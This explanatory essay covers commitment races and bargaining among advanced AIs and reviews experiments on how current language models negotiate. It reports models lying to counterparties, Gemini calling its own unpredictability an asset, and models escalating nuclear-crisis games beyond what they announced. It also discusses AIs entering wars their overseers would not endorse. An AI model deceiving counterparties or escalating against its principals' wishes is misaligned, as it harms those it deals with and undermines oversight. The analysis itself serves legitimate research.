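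Some agreements have to be made before the thinking is done, even if nobody is racing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that certain mutually beneficial deals depend on both sides being unsure about the future. Suppose two companies each have an even chance of capturing a whole market, and each would rather have half of it for certain. They can agree now to share it, but once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to agree. A superintelligence that refused all commitments until it had finished thinking would lose deals like this one, so it has to judge which commitments can safely wait.

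### An optimist who changed his or her mind

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argues that agents don't have to hurry at all. It mainly considers civilisations so far apart that they can bargain only by simulating each other. Neither can see the other's commitment until it runs the simulation, so each can think for as long as it likes before running it. The only other limit is that an agent can't use so much computing power to decide that others can no longer simulate it.

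Each side still has to commit without seeing the other's choice, so their demands may overlap. The post proposes a rule to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, and then destroys another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss triggers further destruction, so both sides drop to 49%, then 48%, then 47.5%, and end up at 47%. The two-point overlap wastes 6% of the pie.

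The extra punishment discourages greed. Without it, a side that demanded 70% would get 70% from an opponent who asked for 30% and 49% from one who asked for 51%, so greed would risk nothing. With it, the greedy side gets only 28% against an opponent who asks for 51%. But that opponent gets just 9%, and the waste grows quickly as demands overlap more. If both sides demand 55%, each gets 35%. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two thirds, neither gets anything. The rule works well only if superintelligences guess each other's demands quite accurately, as the post's author expected.

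Within a day, the author began to doubt the solution, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent so accurately that it learned the opponent's commitment before making its own. On 13 April the author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but by 16 April had found what might be a fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns opponents that have made themselves impossible to negotiate with, each of which the post calls a rock with an ultimatum. The post had treated standing firm as the way to deal with them. But suppose an agent makes an exception and yields to rocks that bound themselves before they could know it would yield. This saves it from pointless fights, and it doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because the exception applies only to those who didn't know about it. If agents generally make this exception, however, those who bind themselves in ignorance win,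 so agents are again rewarded for committing before they have thought.

A commenter had argued that refusing a rock's terms can deter whoever decided to create the rock. The author came to think this might better explain why races could end fairly, but was less certain that they would. In a 2026 comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, the author proposed the pie rule again and disowned the rest of the post. The rule may still help limit the damage when demands overlap, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would easily avoid the race.

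### Opening and closing information channels

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes in its model each AI's choice of whether to learn what the other has committed to. Two AIs first prepare, then begin bargaining once each knows which program the other has finally chosen. While preparing, an AI can think or develop better ways to make commitments. It can open or close a channel, such as a server both trust, through which it learns of the other's commitments. It can also bind itself in part and leave the rest for later, for instance by handing its decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory.

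Partial commitments give premise 4 some support, because an AI can settle what it is sure about and keep thinking about everything else. But they can still do irreversible harm. If Alice binds herself never to accept less than 50% of a resource and Bob never to accept less than 60%, they cannot reach a deal, however much they think afterward. A careless commitment might also rule out safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that would leave all of them at least as well off.

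Suppose Alice has worked out a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Bob might use the delay to bind himself to a high demand. With the payoffs in the table, he is sure of 8 if he knows that Alice will see his commitment and swerve. To prevent this, she can visibly close her channel, so that she can't see his commitment, until her own is ready. Bob can then no longer influence her by daring, and he does better by daring only if he thinks she is more than 40% likely to swerve anyway. Closing the channel therefore protects Alice only if Bob already expects that she is fairly likely to dare. Bob may close his own channel for the same reason, and then each has to guess what the other will do.

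Keeping a channel open is also risky. DiGiovanni notes that even if Alice can't write a program that demands more when Bob has looked at her commitment, she could wait until she sees him look it up on the server and then lock in a high demand.

The model covers only two AIs at a time and leaves out their reputations. An AI that expects to bargain with many others might avoid aggressive commitments because they would make enemies. But Schelling observed that negotiating with many employers can help a union stand firm against any one of them, since a concession to one would weaken its position with the rest.

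## What the assumption of perfect agents can and cannot show

The agents in most arguments about commitment races have to guess what others will do, but they never miscalculate or act out of habit, and real AIs might do both. How far Baker's claim holds therefore depends on how closely real systems will resemble these ideal agents, and on what theorists originally wanted the ideal for.

Drescher's reply to Baker gave a sympathetic account of why theorists began assuming perfect agents. Nobody knew how people would build a superintelligence, so theorists couldn't study its training or likely faults. But if they assumed that all sides would play perfectly, few enough possibilities remained to reason about. Chess players do something similar with strangers. A stranger who can force checkmate in two moves will do so if they play perfectly, and we can predict this without knowing anything else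 about them. If they might blunder, they could make almost any legal move.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. We can base the prediction on the goal its designers gave it, on the human mind they copied it from, or on what would be useful for almost any goal. Only the third method works when we know nothing about how the AI was made. It also becomes more reliable as the AI becomes more intelligent, because a smarter agent is more likely to see what its goals require.

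Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the entries on AI, states the idea more exactly. Its entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. If you had good reason to expect a superintelligence to overestimate the number of hydrogen atoms in a star by 10%, it could use the same reasoning to correct its estimate. You also couldn't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than its own. If someone predicts that a paperclip maximiser would do one thing, and you can see that another would produce more paperclips, you should doubt the prediction.

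*Unbounded analysis* defends reasoning about machines that nobody could build, using chess as an example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. Shannon understood what a chess program had to do, as Poe had not, even though no computer could run his program and another 47 years passed before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion.

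The same article warns that an idealisation can remove the difficulty it should help us understand. For example, if we assume that an AI can exactly simulate a successor it has designed, we also assume that the AI is larger than the successor, and so we skip the hard question of how it could trust something more capable than itself. Similarly, two rivals can't each be large enough to simulate the other in full, so a model of bargaining in which each knows exactly what the other will do leaves out much of what makes bargaining hard.

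### A bound, a standard and a prediction

Cryptographers often assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they don't believe this usually happens. They assume the worst case because a cipher that holds against the strongest attacker will also hold against weaker ones.

Perfect agents can also serve as a standard of rational conduct. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* looks for a standard that machines with limited computing power could meet, but it starts from the usual one, that a rational agent does whatever has the highest expected utility given its beliefs. Such an agent need not know everything, and a group of them may still get bad results. Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then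 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two players who couldn't count to 100 would be unable to reason back from the last round, so each could keep the other cooperating by threatening to defect.

To predict that real AIs will be perfect agents, we need evidence about what people will actually build, and proofs about ideal agents can't supply it. Even if the prediction is right, it may not tell us much about particular choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an AI's past decisions determine what it will do in a new environment. If we assume that the AI is competent and chooses optimally, its past decisions narrow the range of possible behaviour but don't settle exactly what it will do. Two AIs studying each other's past decisions would face the same limit.

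The part of Baker's claim about human advice needs only a fairly modest prediction, that a superintelligence will be efficient relative to humans when it bargains. A commenter on Arbital had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on the AI being better than people in every way, and thought this threshold mattered only for how hard it would be for humans to do anything useful. Baker's argument is about that difficulty, so efficiency is the right concept for it.

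AIs that are efficient relative to humans could still fight each other. Such an AI can be wrong about a rival's strength, as long as no human can tell in which direction. But the rival may be able to predict the error and take advantage of it.

### Why perfect play is not the worst case

People planning against a single hostile AI are being cautious when they assume it is a perfect agent, because safeguards that would contain a perfect agent would also contain one that makes mistakes.

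The same assumption can be optimistic when the question is whether several AIs will fight. Drescher pointed out that an AI that starts a war may have misjudged its opponent or made a mistake in readying its weapons, and that its victim may have misjudged the aggressor. An AI might also make a hasty commitment because it overlooked something obvious. Assuming that the AIs are perfect rules out these causes of war before asking how likely war is. It leaves only the causes that Fearon found even among fully rational parties, such as secrets and unenforceable promises.

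The hopeful assumption also has to hold for every AI strong enough to do serious harm. Drescher warns in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* that a single AI could ruin the coordination of all the others. If each of ten AIs had an independent 95% chance of being reliably good at bargaining, the chance that all ten were would be about 60%.

When Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, debated how much ideal agents can tell us about the future of AI, Yudkowsky objected that calling the world messy means little unless one can say which way the mess pushes. Ngo thought that it pushes reality away from what the abstraction predicts. For bargaining, we can partly answer Yudkowsky. Misjudged opponents and faulty weapons will tend to cause wars, but other imperfections prevent them. Agents that can't bind themselves can't take part in a commitment race, and an agent with an ingrained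 sense of fairness may turn down a gamble that a cold calculation would favour. Imperfect agents can therefore do worse than perfect ones, but sometimes they can do better.

### A mistaken estimate of strength

In the earlier dispute over $100, A and B are evenly matched and a war would cost each of them $20. If both know this, they both prefer any split that gives A between $30 and $70 to a war. If A wrongly believes that it has an 80% chance of winning, it expects $60 from a war. B would still let it have up to $70, so a deal is possible. But if A believes its chance is 95%, it expects $75, and no split satisfies both.

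More generally, a deal is still possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 140%, because a war would destroy 40% of the prize. Small errors need not rule out peace, and the more destructive a war would be, the larger the errors must be to prevent a deal.

Perfect reasoners would correct even large errors of this kind. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Two players each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to a contest, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a small cost, say 0.1. If either declines, both get 0. A naive player assumes the other die is equally likely to show any number, and so agrees to a contest after rolling a 4, 5 or 6. Two naive players therefore enter a contest in a quarter of games, each expecting to gain.

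A more careful player considers what the opponent's willingness to fight reveals. A naive opponent who agrees must have at least a 4. Against such an opponent, a 4 can only tie or lose, and a 5 only breaks even before the cost, so only a 6 is worth fighting with. Two players who reason this way fight once in 36 games, when both have a 6, and then they tie and each lose the cost. A player who foresees this declines even with a 6. So two perfect reasoners who know each other to be perfect never fight, however good their private information looks.

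Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this for conflicts in which war requires both sides to stand firm, either side can choose a settlement instead, and both sides had the same beliefs before receiving any private information. They also show that leaders can ignore bad news, or fail to notice what the absence of a report implies, and still avoid such wars, provided they never rule out the truth and their errors meet one further technical condition. This helps the optimist, because it means AIs well short of perfection could also avoid these wars.

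But the players in the dice game must also trust each other's reasoning. Suppose two perfect players each suspect that the other might be naive. A player who rolls a 6 does well against a naive opponent, so agreeing to fight with a 6 becomes worthwhile once the chance that the opponent is naive exceeds about 5.6%. If both players put the chance above that, they fight whenever both roll a 6, although neither is naive. The existence of some fallible AIs could therefore bring back a few wars even between AIs that make no mistakes.

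The other assumptions may fail too. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that war becomes possible again if the parties start from different beliefs, as two AIs with different training might. An attacker also doesn't need its victim's consent to start a war. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, argue that two of Fey and Ramsay's assumptions are implausible, and show that without either one, sufficiently optimistic parties sometimes go to war. Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions to separate the effect of optimism from other causes of war, and didn't claim that they hold in all conflicts.

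AIs may also have more trouble than states in judging each other's strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images can reveal roughly how much computing capacity a rival has, but not which algorithms it runs. Strength becomes even harder to judge if developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, though spies in the rival's project would help. In the example, A had to overestimate its chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points to make a deal impossible. An error that large is easier to make when the rival's strength depends on hidden software than when it depends on tanks that can be counted.

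### The argument from descent and training

Drescher thought that theorists no longer had to assume perfect agents. She expected superintelligences to descend from language models, and people know a good deal about how those learn. Researchers can ask which kinds of training lead an AI to which decision theory, and she thought they could ask the same about bargaining. Her starting assumption was that superintelligences would be about as flawed as the US National Security Agency or the Department of Defense, but in different ways. In particular, they might never have examined their bargaining habits.

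For example, suppose developers train an AI to sell goods, and it learns to make take-it-or-leave-it demands. Customers accept 95% of the time, which earns the AI an extra $10. Otherwise, it loses a sale worth $20. The demand brings in $8.50 on average, so training reinforces the habit. Later, the AI makes the same kind of demand to a rival AI, and this time a refusal leads to a war that costs it $1,000. Even if the rival is just as likely to accept, the habit now loses $40.50 on average, a loss the AI would not have foreseen from its excellent sales record.

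According to Drescher, training in a generally cooperative environment would teach an AI to look for gains from trade, while training in a hostile one would teach it to look for ways to exploit others. The Kimi experiment suggests that such differences in training can change an AI's basic views about how to make decisions, since training a model against its own copies changed which decision theory it endorsed.

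A defender of Baker can reply that an AI with such a habit is not yet a superintelligence. Arbital uses this argument against people who call corporations superintelligent. Corporations persist for years in mistakes that outsiders can see, and their share prices often jump when they dismiss a bad chief executive. By that standard, an AI as flawed as a defence department would not be superintelligent either.

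This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes Baker's claim less useful. If AIs with the power to start a catastrophic war still make such mistakes, it isn't very reassuring that later ones won't. The commenter on Arbital also thought that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when an AI becomes better than people in every way. Someone who replied conceded that arguments often work with a weaker assumption than efficiency.

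The more substantial reply is that a superintelligence will find and correct its errors. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, by Yudkowsky and Bagiński, gives two reasons to expect this: the practical ways of creating a very capable AI involve strong and general optimisation, and such an AI would then optimise itself. This could happen fast. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to far surpassing every human in three days, without studying any human games. Another commenter on Arbital argued that a superintelligence would not knowingly keep a bias and would predict its own remaining errors better than humans could, so it would already have corrected any error a human could point out.

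This reply is convincing for mistakes that people can describe in advance. A superintelligence that thought about it would hardly overlook the difference between losing a $20 sale and fighting a $1,000 war. But AlphaGo Zero learned from a huge number of games against itself, each with a clear winner. An AI can't learn which demands cause wars by fighting a huge number of real ones, and practising against copies of itself would mainly teach it how to deal with copies.

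An AI may also have no reason to look for some of its faults. Bostrom notes that an agent gains little by removing inconsistencies in its beliefs that nobody is likely to exploit, and that it may even prefer to stay ignorant for strategic reasons. A flaw that matters only in disputes with equals could therefore survive for a long time in an AI that has no equals. If the AI foresees such a dispute, it has an excellent reason to examine how it bargains, because the stakes are high. The danger is greatest when it doesn't foresee the dispute. Kokotajlo similarly worries that an AI might adopt a narrow way of reasoning because it works well in the absence of comparable agents, and then be caught in a commitment race before it can adopt a better one.

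The prospect that an AI will correct itself therefore supports Baker's view of an AI that has already examined how it bargains. It doesn't show whether an AI will examine its bargaining before the first serious dispute.

### Power without bargaining skill

An AI could become powerful enough to take part in such a dispute through skill in a single field. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* counts an AI as advanced if it can engineer, for instance, rapidly self-replicating infrastructure or molecular nanotechnology. States and other AIs would have to negotiate with such an AI even if it had never practised negotiating. Bostrom accepts that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain. If an AI's makers had tested it only on engineering problems, they might not discover that it bargains badly until it met a rival of similar strength.

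General intelligence should make up for some of this. An AI that can out-engineer everybody else could probably learn game theory quickly, or it could consult another AI that specialises in negotiation. Bostrom remarks that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. But the AI has to realise that it needs advice before it makes an irreversible demand, and it has to find an adviser it can trust, which may be difficult if the best negotiators work for its rivals.

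Yudkowsky and Bagiński expect powerful AIs to be highly optimised, but they describe an exception. People might create a very capable AI by applying a lot of computing power to known algorithms, and then somehow prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. Developers could have good safety reasons for this. The AI could still study bargaining and plan around its known weaknesses, but it could not retrain itself to remove the habits its makers had left in it.

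## How current AI models bargain

An AI's bargaining habits may outlast its training, so the habits of current models are worth knowing. Since 2025, researchers have had language models haggle over prices, trade second-hand goods for their owners, simulate nuclear crises and read each other's code. If superintelligences descend from language models, as Drescher expects, these experiments are the closest we have to direct evidence of how they will bargain at first.

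### Finding gains and claiming them

If Baker's argument is right, better reasoners will strike better deals. They could do so by wasting less, which helps both sides, or by taking more from the other side.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in over 25,000 negotiations, using exercises adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, and each knows only its own payoffs and what it will get if the talks fail. In one exercise, they have to agree on several terms of a job offer at once. The two sides care about different terms, so both can gain if each gives way on the terms it cares less about.

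In one bargaining task, 23 pairs of business students achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 achieved 96%, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, and two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 75%. The researchers then added software that made each model keep track of what the other side wanted and plan each round. Opus 4.5 rose to 90% and Gemini to 86%, about level with the students, while GPT-5 had little room to improve. GPT-5's result without the software supports the optimists, at least for copies of one model in a task where both sides can gain.

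GPT-5 bought a property from students who had reached the last lecture of their negotiation course. Price was the only issue, and GPT-5 used its skill to claim 60% of the gains. In a hiring exercise with several issues, students who had just received extra coaching got 54%, which was not significantly more than half.

Even more capable models sometimes failed to reach a deal. In negotiations between different models, GPT-5 reached a deal 96% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, the least reliable of the 13, did so 79% of the time. About 8% of the students' price negotiations with GPT-5 ended without a deal. The researchers chose the 13 from several hundred models, partly by testing whether they would walk away when no deal could benefit both sides, so a random selection would probably have done worse.

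In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave each of them $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in an online market, and the employees could not intervene. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

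Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

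A higher price gives the seller exactly what the buyer loses, so these figures show that Opus won larger shares. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus may have found trades that would otherwise not have happened, or it may have taken them from people with Haiku. The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides.

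### Models from different developers

Three models from rival companies all negotiated well in the business-school exercises, but they differed greatly in honesty. AI judges, whose verdicts Zhu and colleagues checked against human ones, gave xAI's Grok 4 a lie rate of 11%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 34% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 40%. These differences are some evidence against the view that able reasoners converge on one way of bargaining, because if they do, rival models might already be starting to resemble each other.

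Lying was often more common when models negotiated only over price. The lying rate of OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 6% in exercises with several issues and 47% in price haggling, probably because nobody can check a claim about costs or a rival offer. A model that lied more than its opponent got a slightly larger share on average. Developers who reward models only for the deals they get may therefore be teaching them to lie, and an AI that has learned to expect lies will be hard to convince even when the other side is telling the truth.

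In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found even sharper differences when he had models lead two nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair and one between each model and a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a player could announce one and take another.

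When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once it escalated further, it usually went beyond what it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time and described its own unpredictability as an asset. GPT-5.2 was mostly truthful and restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, sometimes by suddenly escalating against an opponent that had come to expect restraint. Claude won all six of its games against the others without a deadline but only two of six with one.

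The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to surrender, but none chose any of them in 329 turns of play. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

This doesn't show that AIs prefer war. Every game ended with a winner, so a player that conceded moved closer to losing, whereas two real states can both gain from a settlement. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the one the player had chosen. The games with and without deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. The sample was also small, at 21 games.

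The results still count against premise 3, that parties good at bargaining will reach agreement with each other. These models assessed their opponents perceptively and often predicted them well, but they seldom used that understanding to calm the crisis. Similarity didn't guarantee peace either, since two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible went nuclear on turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7.

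### Instructions and ingrained habits

If deadlines did change GPT-5.2's behaviour, they did so without retraining. Direct instructions had less effect in the office market. Some employees told their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to bargain hard. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions made no significant difference to whether an item sold or what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand.

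*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) suggests the opposite. It describes a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents. In about 120,000 negotiations, warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well an agent did, much as theories of human negotiation would predict. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic's employees expressed their wishes in an interview of less than ten minutes, while the contestants deliberately designed a negotiator. It seems that careful instructions can change a lot even if a passing request to be tough changes little.

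AI models have some bargaining habits that nobody asked for. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants shopped for services in a simulated market, and every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Sellers who replied first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer. This gives sellers more reason to reply quickly than to offer a good price, much as a commitment race rewards agents for binding themselves before they have finished thinking. Developers could probably train this habit away now that they know about it, but they can't do the same for habits nobody has looked for.

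### Reading each other's code and recognising a copy

Recent models defect against each other in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that they nearly always defected in four social dilemmas unless the experimenters added a mechanism to sustain cooperation, such as repeated play or reputation. GPT-4o, an older model, was more cooperative. But when the experimenters let the population of models adapt, the cooperative models disappeared and payoffs fell for all the models.

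Letting models read each other's code is another way to support cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each model wrote a program that could read its opponent's program before choosing an action. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. The experimenters also gave models cooperative, deceptive or purely payoff-maximising aims and let the population evolve, and it settled close to program equilibria. So current models can already do some of the reasoning that optimists expect of superintelligences. But an equilibrium can be a bad outcome, as when two programs that always defect play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

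Models might also cooperate because they recognise each other as alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a similarity score for their opponent, from 0% to 100%, before one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model made the choice ten times at every score. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached some point between 60% and 80%.

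Some of them treated the score as a probability. Suppose the score is the chance *p* that the opponent makes the same choice, and that otherwise the opponent defects. With the payoffs from the Kimi experiment, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone cooperator loses 1. Cooperating then yields *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average and defecting yields 0, so cooperating is better when *p* is above 50%.

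GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity to the other player, and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven games out of ten at 80% similarity, but less often at higher scores and finally not at all. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini both learned that they were 90% alike, Gemini would cooperate and GPT would take advantage of it by defecting.

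Some models also cooperated much less when the researchers described the score as a measure of differences. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise, and models that read each other's reasoning tended to judge that they were very similar to each other. A rival could exploit any of these tendencies by making itself look like a copy.

Even an honest score would help less with a bargaining problem. Kundu and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game, exact copies who take their similarity into account will choose the best outcome in which they all act alike. But if both firms in the harbour case follow the rule "insist on the site that suits you", they act alike and get nothing. They need to share a better rule, such as tossing a coin, and there may be no obvious one when the parties' positions differ.

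### Proofs and judgement calls

Whether an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself depends on its decision theory. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so it favours cooperation. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to view this theory more favourably. Caspar Oesterheld and others first established the trend in 2025. Training Kimi against copies of itself pushed it towards causal decision theory instead. Capability and training can therefore have opposite effects on a model's decision theory, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger in a superintelligence.

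No experiment can show which theory is correct. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions like this conceptual, meaning that there is no accepted method for settling them but people can make progress by arguing. One of their examples is which equilibrium is fair when a game has several. A proof can settle whether a set of axioms contradicts itself, so that question is not conceptual.

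Researchers collected 951 critiques of philosophical and other arguments, rated them by hand, and tested how well models could judge them. One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This critique is mistaken because the first premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

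Newer and larger models generally did better. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, counting bad errors more heavily. GPT-5 had the best score, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It improved Claude Opus 4.1 slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over. The scores are limited because they mostly measure agreement with one person, Emery Cooper.

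Those models all date from August 2025 or earlier, and AI has since become much better at mathematics. Cooper and colleagues treat mathematical problems as typical non-conceptual questions. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization. Such a proof is extremely hard to find, but mathematicians can check it line by line or have a program do so, as the proof checker Lean did here. Developers can therefore reward a model for correct proofs, and people can rely on a proof they could not have found themselves.

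A choice of bargaining method has no such check, because proving that a bargaining solution follows from its axioms doesn't show that a rival will accept those axioms.

Developers could instead let an AI bargain in simulations and reward it for its payoffs, which are easy to measure. But a high score only shows that a method works under the conditions of the simulation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested a negotiating program that had learned by trial and error in isolated one-to-one negotiations. It found deals far less often when rivals competed with it for scarce customers. A version trained against rivals avoided that problem but failed because the data it received in use differed from its training data. Neither program was a language model. A general reasoner would probably adapt better, but its developers would also have to guess what opponents it would meet.

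Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off. In April 2026, DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material. He called this evidence anecdotal, and said that models helped with some conceptual tasks and that the number of such tasks might soon grow quickly. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so his assessment may be out of date.

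DiGiovanni planned tests that would give a firmer answer. They would check, for instance, whether a model recommends irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether it is overconfident on questions that divide experts. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives more detail on how to run such tests and what should count as an unambiguous mistake. By looking only for clear mistakes, DiGiovanni avoids having to decide which bargaining method is best.

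### From current models to superintelligence

Some of these weaknesses will surely disappear. A superintelligence would not take the first offer out of habit, and it would probably find nearly all the joint gains in a job negotiation, since GPT-5 already comes close. DiGiovanni is unsure how well evidence from current models will transfer to future ones.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how two superintelligences would divide those gains. Opus got better prices from Haiku because it was the stronger model, an advantage neither of two equally strong AIs would have. None of the experiments combined binding commitments with stakes the models had reason to care about. The programs in the open-source games were binding, but the models played for points. In the nuclear crises, the models' announcements weren't binding.

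The evidence is more useful for predicting how the AIs that come before superintelligence will bargain. People may let AIs only somewhat better than current models negotiate for companies or governments, and even make commitments that bind later AIs. Such an AI could be brilliant at mathematics and still judge poorly when to back down. Its owners might not find out in time, since even the employees in Anthropic's market, who could compare four sets of deals, hardly noticed when a weaker model had bargained for them.

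## Leaving the method to the AI or settling it beforehand

Companies and governments may soon let AIs make binding deals. Developers can prepare either by leaving later, more capable AIs to work out how to bargain, or by choosing a bargaining solution now and training many AIs to follow it. Drescher mentioned both options in her reply to Baker. She thought people could leave the problem to AIs only if they made sure the AIs would reflect on how they bargain. If that proved unreliable, people could still pick a solution, even at random, and train enough AIs to adopt it that future AIs would expect it of each other.

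Leaving the method to AIs relies on premise 5, that the method an AI settles on will also be good by human standards. Training AIs towards one solution relies more on the judgement of the people who pick it.

### The case for waiting

People know too little about bargaining to choose a good method now. Dai made little progress on commitment races in more than a decade, but a superintelligence might get further in a day. An AI that chooses later will also know more about its rivals, such as how they make decisions and whether it can read their code.

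Even researchers who worry about AI conflict partly agree with Baker here. In the LessWrong discussion of commitment races, DiGiovanni wrote that the most promising approach was mostly to let smarter AIs choose the bargaining strategy. He thought humans' job was to put safeguards such as SPIs in place before it was too late. Kokotajlo agreed about leaving the choice to AIs, and added that they could also delay it for a while. Both accept that humans needn't work out the best bargaining maths, but neither concludes that humans have nothing to do.

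Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni drew a practical lesson from this in 2022, when they examined whether technical work on AI conflict could make a difference. They argued that if helpful AIs will one day do such research far faster than people can, people should set aside the questions that can wait and study how to use those AIs well. They suggested, among other things, a manual for the people who will oversee the AIs. It would explain how to train AIs to avoid known failures of cooperation, and it might recommend keeping them from some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

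Leaving the choice of bargaining method to the AI works only if the AI thinks before it commits itself and has sound standards for judging its own thinking. A commitment race, in which each side rushes to commit before the other, can make it commit too early. Developers or earlier AIs can also make commitments on its behalf before it has thought. Whether its standards are sound is hard to check, because nobody can verify a choice of bargaining method the way they can verify a proof.

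DiGiovanni faces this problem himself, since he hopes to hand open questions about SPIs to AI assistants. His group is developing a benchmark to find out which of these tasks AIs can do reliably. For instance, an AI might have to reproduce the group's unpublished results, or notice that a document conflates two ideas. Such tests can reveal poor reasoning, but they can't confirm an answer that no human has reached, because they only compare an AI's answers with what people already know.

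### How a well-meaning AI can still start a war

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked whether even an intent-aligned AI might enter an unendorsed conflict, meaning one that its overseers would have rejected on reflection when they deployed the AI. A war can count as unendorsed even if the overseers approve of it when it starts, because something may have distorted their judgement since deployment.

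For a conflict to occur, the AI must either lack a skill it needs to avoid the conflict or misunderstand what its overseers want, and consulting the overseers must also fail to prevent it.

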